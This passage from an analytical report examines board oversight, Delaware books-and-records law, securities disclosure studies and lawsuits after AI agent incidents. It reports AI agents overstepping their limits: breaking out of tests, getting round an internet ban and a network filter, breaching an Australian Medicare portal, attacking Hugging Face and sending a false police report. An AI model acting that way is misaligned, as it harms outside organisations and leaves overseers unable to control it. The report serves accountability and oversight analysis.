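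An early notice can be wrong, and it can help other attackers if it describes an unrepaired flaw to the wrong person. Both are reasons to keep it short and send it securely. In mid-August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia which server its agent had entered, when, and which records to check. It could have sent the rest later. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

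The same article describes activity by OpenAI's agents on several other Australian government services, including ones for crime statistics and fire history. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon said the company was searching its records back to November 2025 and had started notifying affected parties immediately. The size of that search is a reason for a board to set its starting date and budget early. If staff choose both, directors can't tell whether staff stopped because they had found everything or had run out of time.

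The reported testimony and correspondence cover the company's actions, but they do not show when OpenAI's directors heard about the Medicare incident or whether anyone asked them to approve delaying notice to Australia. If a committee did approve the delay, the minutes should list the missing facts and set a date for notifying Australia even if those facts were still missing.

Anthropic made a comparable disclosure on July 30. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The first test took place more than three months before the announcement, but that interval alone would be an unfair measure of delay because it penalises a company for searching its old records. Directors should ask how long the company took to warn each victim after its staff discovered the breach. At the Australian hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of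 safeguards, testified that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

### Earlier warnings from staff

The *New York Times* reported in September that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about the company's tests months before the attack. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

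A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also recognised "a need to move faster", according to a reprint of the article in DT Next. The workers spoke anonymously, but the emails support their account. The warnings they describe went to executives, so a director who read all the board's papers would still have missed them if an executive had left them out.

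In November, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, cited five people familiar with the matter. They said that OpenAI employees had complained to senior leaders and directors about weak protection of the company's technology, and that some complaints predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some of the employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

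OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and foreign governments, and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) adds that the company says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

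These complaints were mostly about people stealing secrets, and only indirectly about agents breaking out of tests. Mediafax reports that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time, which is closer to the failures of July, but it attributes this to Reuters' sources, not to a warning that directors received. It is also unclear from the accounts which directors heard the complaints and when. Most of OpenAI's board has changed since 2023, so a warning to an earlier board does not show what today's directors knew.

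### When an earlier incident becomes a red flag

A shareholder bringing a red-flag claim can hold an incident against directors only for what happens after they learn of it. The shareholder would probably also need to identify a breach of law, as in the SolarWinds case.

The outcome of a shareholder's claim over the attack on Hugging Face would depend on what directors knew when the tests restarted on July 7. If they knew about the internet access in May and the message board in June, and let the tests restart without asking whether the company had closed either route, a court could infer that they had ignored a known danger. If they had heard only that the software store had failed and that engineers had repaired it, the claim would be weak. If they had heard nothing, the shareholder would have to argue that the board had no reporting system for AI safety, and OpenAI could point to its safety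 committee in response.

The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack could not have warned anyone about it. The events of May came before the breach, but in those events agents got around a ban on internet access, whereas the Medicare agent was supposed to look up public statistics. The agents' takeover of a German wiki that spring was a closer warning, because they took control of somebody else's website. Even if directors knew about the wiki at the time, one takeover of a dormant site would probably not support a finding of bad faith.

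The delay in telling Australia is different because the Hugging Face attack was already public by August 12. Directors who learned of the Medicare breach that month and agreed to keep quiet would have struggled to describe it as an isolated surprise. The delay deserves the criticism it received, but on its own it would make a poor oversight claim. Waiting for better facts is still a decision, and courts usually protect decisions unless directors knew that the law required prompt notice. The shareholder would also have to separate the cost of the delay from the cost of the breach.

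OpenAI had more warning before a later incident. On September 20, according to the company, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. Before the incident, it had announced repairs after Hugging Face and restarted its largest training run. The July attack would count heavily against directors if they knew in August that nobody had tested the new barriers and allowed the restart anyway, but not if they relied on test results in good faith. The prompt pause would also help them.

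Directors can differ in what they know. Christiano joined the safety committee on September 9, so a claim about the July attack could not rest on what he knew as a director. For later incidents, a judge might more readily infer that he understood a technical warning, as the court did with the experts on Clovis's board.

Under the McDonald's ruling, the warnings executives received about monitoring could also matter to a claim against the officers themselves. Rejecting an employee's advice about a schedule is not enough to show bad faith, but an executive who knew the monitoring was inadequate and kept this from directors when they asked would be much more exposed.

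Directors need to see incidents together to recognise repeated failures. Each report of a serious incident should list earlier incidents with a similar cause, along with the repair that managers promised for each one and the test of that repair. On July 7, such a list would have put the May internet access, the June alert and the July outage on one page. If directors had read that page and approved the restart without asking a question, the list would also have given a shareholder good evidence against them.

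What staff told a director before an incident could also matter afterwards. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned the company that some new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control, according to the Hindustan Times. If OpenAI adopts a design that hides its models' reasoning, and its monitors then miss an attack, a shareholder will want to know what the board member who discussed the subject with Balesni told the other directors.

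## How shareholders and regulators test a board's record

A shareholder who suspects that directors ignored an AI incident needs specific facts for her complaint, so she usually starts by asking the company for its board papers. The records she gets depend on what the board wrote down and on a Delaware statute that became much stricter in 2025.

### From a demand to a settlement

A books-and-records demand is a shareholder's sworn request to inspect company documents under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. The shareholder must give a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement, and describe the documents she wants. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. She needs to show only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law.

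Press reports can help shareholders establish a basis for demanding a company's records. In a case about the media company Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two in March 2026 that judges may consider evidence that emerges after the demand, but only in exceptional circumstances (Rosenello and Brown, *Hindsight Is 20/20*, 2026). The case also dealt with information from confidential sources (Barnard, *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions*). An OpenAI shareholder could therefore probably cite the *New York Times* report about employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring, even though the newspaper didn't name them.

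When a company gives a shareholder papers, it can require her to agree that they all count as part of any complaint she later files, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. If she quotes a warning from one board paper and managers reported a repair in the next, the judge can then read both.

Before suing on the company's behalf, a shareholder must ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Since a 2021 case about Facebook, Delaware judges have asked whether each director gained personally from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or depends on someone to whom either applies. Asking is futile if the answer is yes for at least half the directors in office when the shareholder files the complaint. A board that replaces several members after an incident is therefore harder to sue, because the newcomers can't be liable for what happened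 before they joined. A shareholder who asks first can usually sue only by showing that the board wrongly refused.

When directors ask a judge to dismiss an oversight lawsuit, the shareholders' own evidence can defeat the claim, as it did in Boeing's second such case. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, shareholders accused the directors of ignoring dozens of warnings in board reports about suppliers, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the claim over the two crashes proceed in 2021, dismissed this one on August 13, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, she noted that the complaint spent 95 pages on routine reports and presentations to the board. She found that the directors had a strong reporting system and had used their judgment about how to respond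 to the information it produced. A warning supports a claim only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

Boeing's reforms after the crashes did not prevent the blowout, but they protected its directors in court. The ruling also gives managers at AI companies a questionable incentive to send the board every warning. Forty warnings of mixed importance are harder to use against directors than a single clear one, so sending everything may improve the board's legal position while making the serious warnings harder to find.

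A shareholder claim that survives a motion to dismiss usually settles without a ruling on what the directors knew. Even at that stage, the board can appoint independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it.

Published rulings do not give a reliable success rate for oversight claims. Some shareholders read the minutes and decide not to sue, others settle before a judge rules, and many complaints combine an oversight claim with several others. Judges have allowed some oversight claims to proceed since 2019, including those against directors of Clovis and Regions, but these cases don't show how likely an average complaint is to get that far.

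### What shareholders may read since 2025

Before 2025, Delaware judges had increasingly given shareholders access to emails and text messages, some many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). But in an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, a judge called formal papers "the starting point (and often the ending point)" of an inspection, and shareholders received emails only if those papers were not enough for their purpose.

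In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect a company's books and records, according to a guide on Mondaq. The change applies to demands made after February 17 of that year and limits the term "books and records" to nine kinds of formal document. The most useful in an oversight case are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of decisions, papers that directors received "in connection with actions taken", and questionnaires about directors' independence. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) notes that the list excludes informal emails. The company may also black out passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

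Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes two exceptions. If the company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". A judge can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that she can't do without them.

The payroll incident described earlier, in which an AI developer's agent broke into a supplier's computers, shows how the rules would apply to a shareholder who has not yet sued.

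| Item | Could she inspect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the safety committee | Yes | On the list |
| Head of safety's paper | Yes | The committee used it to decide whether agents could restart |
| Lawyer's memo to the committee | Only if she also overcomes privilege | On the list, but confidential legal advice |
| Emails between the head of safety and the committee chair | Only with a compelling need | Not on the list |
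| Agent's log | Only with a compelling need | Not on the list |

The second row depends on the committee having made a decision. If its members had only read the paper, the company could argue that they took no action and so the paper was not on the list. The statute does not define "action". Directors who want to show what they read should record a decision on each serious incident, even if they decide only to wait for more facts.

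These limits apply mainly before a lawsuit. Once a shareholder's case survives a motion to dismiss, she can demand emails through ordinary discovery, but she may need those emails to write a complaint that survives the motion.

### How courts have applied the new list

Robert Moran, the former chief executive and largest outside shareholder of the events platform Unation, said its chairman had withheld information about its finances from him. Because Unation did not defend the case, Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, took Moran's allegations as true and gave him nearly everything he asked for.

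Wright, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, also had to decide which documents could replace missing minutes and accounts. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) reports that he required a substitute to contain substantially the same information, alone or with other documents, and to let a reasonable person draw substantially the same conclusions. If a safety committee kept no minutes of its meeting about an escaped agent, a shareholder could use this test to request the emails in which members recorded their decisions. But nobody argued the other side, so the case is a weak guide to what a company that contests such a request would have to produce.

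Dayforce, a payroll software company, fought its shareholders' request for records about its sale to the investment firm Thoma Bravo for about $12.3 billion. The shareholders wanted to know when the chief executive had discussed keeping his job. The company had handed over 54 documents. Its directors had also met in private sessions, and some minutes of those sessions did not exist, although the company later described the discussions in the proxy statement it sent to shareholders before they voted on the sale.

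In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) found a credible basis for suspicion but refused to order the emails and notes. Older cases had allowed shareholders to use such material to fill gaps in minutes. Mitchell reasoned that, under the amended statute, a gap in the minutes does not prove that other records exist or that the shareholder needs them. Mitchell did order Dayforce to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings, because they showed what information directors had when they considered the sale. The parties could still ask a judge to review Mitchell's report.

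Paramount's shareholders had made their demand in 2024, so the old statute applied, and they did better under it. Hoodline (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Court of Chancery ordered Paramount to hand over emails from three members of a special committee but not from Paramount's officers.

All these disputes concerned deals or share values, so it is unclear how a judge would treat a demand about safety. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, a December 2025 case described in Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026), another magistrate selected the formal documents that a shareholder needed to value his stake. A shareholder investigating an AI incident would need different documents, and the judge might be more willing to order the company to produce a log if the board papers described the incident in a single line. The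 legislature has not revisited the subject. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes changes to three other sections.

### Fuller papers or emptier ones

The amendments could improve board papers, because a company with proper minutes can usually keep its emails private. But they could also lead companies to leave sensitive facts out of those papers, because shareholders now see the minutes first and often see nothing else.

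Lawyers' advice gives some support to both predictions. Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, tells boards to write minutes that reflect how much each subject mattered, even though Dayforce did not have to hand over its emails despite having thin minutes. Mondaq's *Stockholders' Increased Use of Delaware Books and Records Demands*, written before the amendments, also recommended detailed minutes, but it advised avoiding or limiting informal messages to the board and reminding executives to be careful with emails and texts. Because both recommendations predate the 2025 statute, a company that now has neat minutes and few emails may simply be following old advice.

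The amendments have weakened one reason to write full minutes. A board that recorded almost nothing used to risk a search of its directors' inboxes. After Dayforce, that risk is smaller for any board that keeps even brief minutes, and brief minutes may protect a board better than none.

Directors need written records to defend themselves. Boeing's directors won in 2026 because the record showed what they had received and how they had responded. Renck describes another case in which board members disagreed about whether they had discussed a matter at a meeting. The judge concluded that they had, because the matter was on the agenda and in the slides, and the meeting had lasted two days.

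Law-firm memos can't settle the question because they show only what companies are told. A proper test would compare board minutes from before and after March 2025, but companies keep those confidential. The incentives suggest that boards will record that they discussed an incident and what they decided, while managers mention the most awkward details by phone. In the payroll case, the minutes might record that directors "discussed network controls" but omit that an engineer had switched off a filter.

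### When shareholders can read legal advice

A company can normally withhold legal advice from shareholders, as it can from anyone else. The main exception comes from *Garner v. Wolfinbarger*, a 1970 decision by a federal appeals court. The court reasoned that directors manage the company for its shareholders' benefit, so shareholders with good cause should sometimes be able to see its legal advice. Judges consider how plausible the claim is, whether it involves a crime, whether the shareholders can get the information elsewhere, and whether they have asked for particular documents or are searching broadly for anything useful. They are more reluctant to order the release of advice about the lawsuit itself.

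The Delaware Supreme Court adopted an exception to attorney-client privilege that can give shareholders access to a company's privileged documents in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Indiana Electrical Workers Pension Trust Fund IBEW* (2014). The *New York Times* had reported that Wal-Mart's Mexican subsidiary paid bribes and that executives in the United States had shut down an internal investigation. A pension fund wanted to know how Wal-Mart had handled the investigation, which the company had passed to a lawyer who was himself under suspicion. The court ordered Wal-Mart to produce privileged documents because the fund had a plausible claim and could not get the information anywhere else. It stressed that the exception was narrow and difficult to satisfy.

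While the fund was fighting for the documents it eventually won, other Wal-Mart shareholders sued without those documents in a federal court in Arkansas. They lost because they could not show that asking the board to sue would be futile. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this loss also barred the Delaware suit, which drew on the documents.

The 2025 amendments do not mention privilege, so a shareholder probably has to satisfy both the amendments' limits on records and the rules on privilege. Much of what Wal-Mart handed over came from officers' files, and a shareholder would now have to show a compelling need for those. A lawyer's memo to a safety committee is easier to obtain if the committee used it to make a decision.

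A good factual paper can help the company keep the lawyer's memo confidential. Suppose the payroll committee had restarted its agents without testing the filter, and one agent had broken into another supplier. If the head of safety's paper showed that nobody had tested the filter, a shareholder could use it to prove that directors knew the danger, and she would struggle to argue that she also needed the memo. Her argument would be much stronger if the memo contained the only account of the filter.

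### What securities filings reveal

Companies listed in the United States publish annual and quarterly reports and announce some major events as they happen. Two studies from 2026 compared these filings with public records of AI incidents.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. They identified the organisation that had developed or used each system and traced it, where they could, to a listed American company. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, more than half of them at Alphabet and Meta. For each incident, they then searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

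Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents in their filings. Three more appeared only through a lawsuit, investigation or similar legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the researchers found general language about the same kind of technology or harm, but only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. Most of the disclosed incidents had affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal action. Zillow, a property company that had used pricing software to help it buy houses, reported a loss of about $304 million, and GM reported costs of about $478 million at Cruise. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed.

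In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked the looser question of whether companies had disclosed the type of risk that later caused harm. They used two AI models to sort incidents from three databases, and passages from company filings, into the same 24 risk types, and people checked samples of the results. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 incidents.

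| | Chincholikar and Chawla | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents compared with filings | 307 | 1,901 |
| What counted as a match | The incident itself or a direct legal consequence | The same type of risk, or a report of the incident |
| Main result | 7 matched (2.3%) | 950 had no match before or after the incident (50%) |
| Incidents the company itself reported | 4 (1.3%) | 33 (1.7%) |

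The main results look very different because the second study accepted a general warning as a match. In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The study counted this incident as covered because Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. It found no match for a change to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. Filings covered the risk types of 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents with no match fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

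Neither study shows what directors knew. Companies have to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single incident is rarely that important to a company of Alphabet's size. Alphabet's board could have read a full report on an incident that never appeared in a filing. At another company, lawyers could repeat a sentence about AI errors every year without any director hearing of a single error. Both studies also depend on incidents that became public, so they leave out most of the near misses that a board should hear about.

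A company's filing can give a shareholder a reason to ask for board papers. If directors have read that the company's AI agents entered outside systems, and the company then tells investors only that agents might do so, the discrepancy could support a demand for the papers. It could also support a separate claim that the company misled investors.

### Private companies and nonprofit parents

The two studies leave out most private developers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but could not include it because it has no such filings.

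Shareholders of a private Delaware company have the same right to inspect its papers, as Moran did at Unation, but fewer of them are likely to use it. Many are employees, some of whom gave up inspection rights in return for shares. Large investors often have a director or observer on the board and can get information without a formal demand. They also have a financial reason to avoid a public dispute before the company lists its shares. Anthropic's listing lets outside investors buy shares and make demands, and obliges the company to publish regular reports.

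OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns shares in the for-profit company and could in principle enforce the duties of the company's directors. But the two boards have almost the same members, so the foundation's directors would largely be deciding whether to investigate themselves.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI's foundation, can demand documents under their own powers instead of section 220, and can sue without first asking the foundation's board to do so. OpenAI has also agreed to regular meetings with California. The attorneys general don't need to show that an incident cost the company money, because their job is to protect the nonprofit's purpose. But an attorney general has many other cases and may prefer a negotiated promise to a public account of what directors knew.

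### Suits and inquiries by mid-November 2026

Shareholders have begun to sue boards over AI, but the cases against Alphabet and Microsoft do not concern escaped agents or failed safeguards. Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers on the company's behalf on November 11 (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026). He alleges that they adopted an unlawful strategy of training models on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints. He also accuses them of ignoring red flags as lawsuits accumulated (Eslinger, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, 2026).

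In a lawsuit, a Microsoft shareholder accuses the company's leaders of misleading investors about its AI business and letting it train software on works it had no licence to use (Perera, 2026, *Microsoft Brass Face Investor Suit Over AI Business Hype*).

| Who sued | Defendants | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet shareholder | 13 directors and officers | Training data and voiceprints | Filed November 11, 2026, in federal court in California; allegations unproven |
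| Microsoft shareholder | The company's leaders | Claims about AI products; training data | Reported July 1, 2026; allegations unproven |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit company | The attack on Hugging Face | Filed November 2026; no court has tested the allegations |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX companies and both OpenAI entities | Cyberattacks and loss of control by AI agents | Announced November 12, 2026; allegations unproven |

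Rosen can point to binding laws on copyright and biometric data, so he avoids the main obstacle in the SolarWinds case. Alphabet's directors could reply that courts have not settled how copyright law applies to AI training, and that they relied on legal advice. Caremark's directors had a similar defense in 1996. Because Alphabet is a Delaware company, the federal judge in California would normally apply Delaware law to its directors' duties. Bongiorno and colleagues had found no Delaware ruling on AI oversight by May, so a court outside the state could be the first to rule on it.

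The nonprofits' suit deals more directly with AI safety, but they are not suing as shareholders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack, the breach of the Australian health portal and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit's aim as stopping development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that AI agents did not attack.

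Official inquiries can get answers sooner than lawsuits. Australia's parliamentary inquiry questioned executives of OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of learning about the Medicare breach. If the California cases proceed, the attorney general and the nonprofits can ask for directors' emails and question the directors under oath, without the limits that section 220 places on shareholders. Shareholders could then use whatever becomes public in their own claims.
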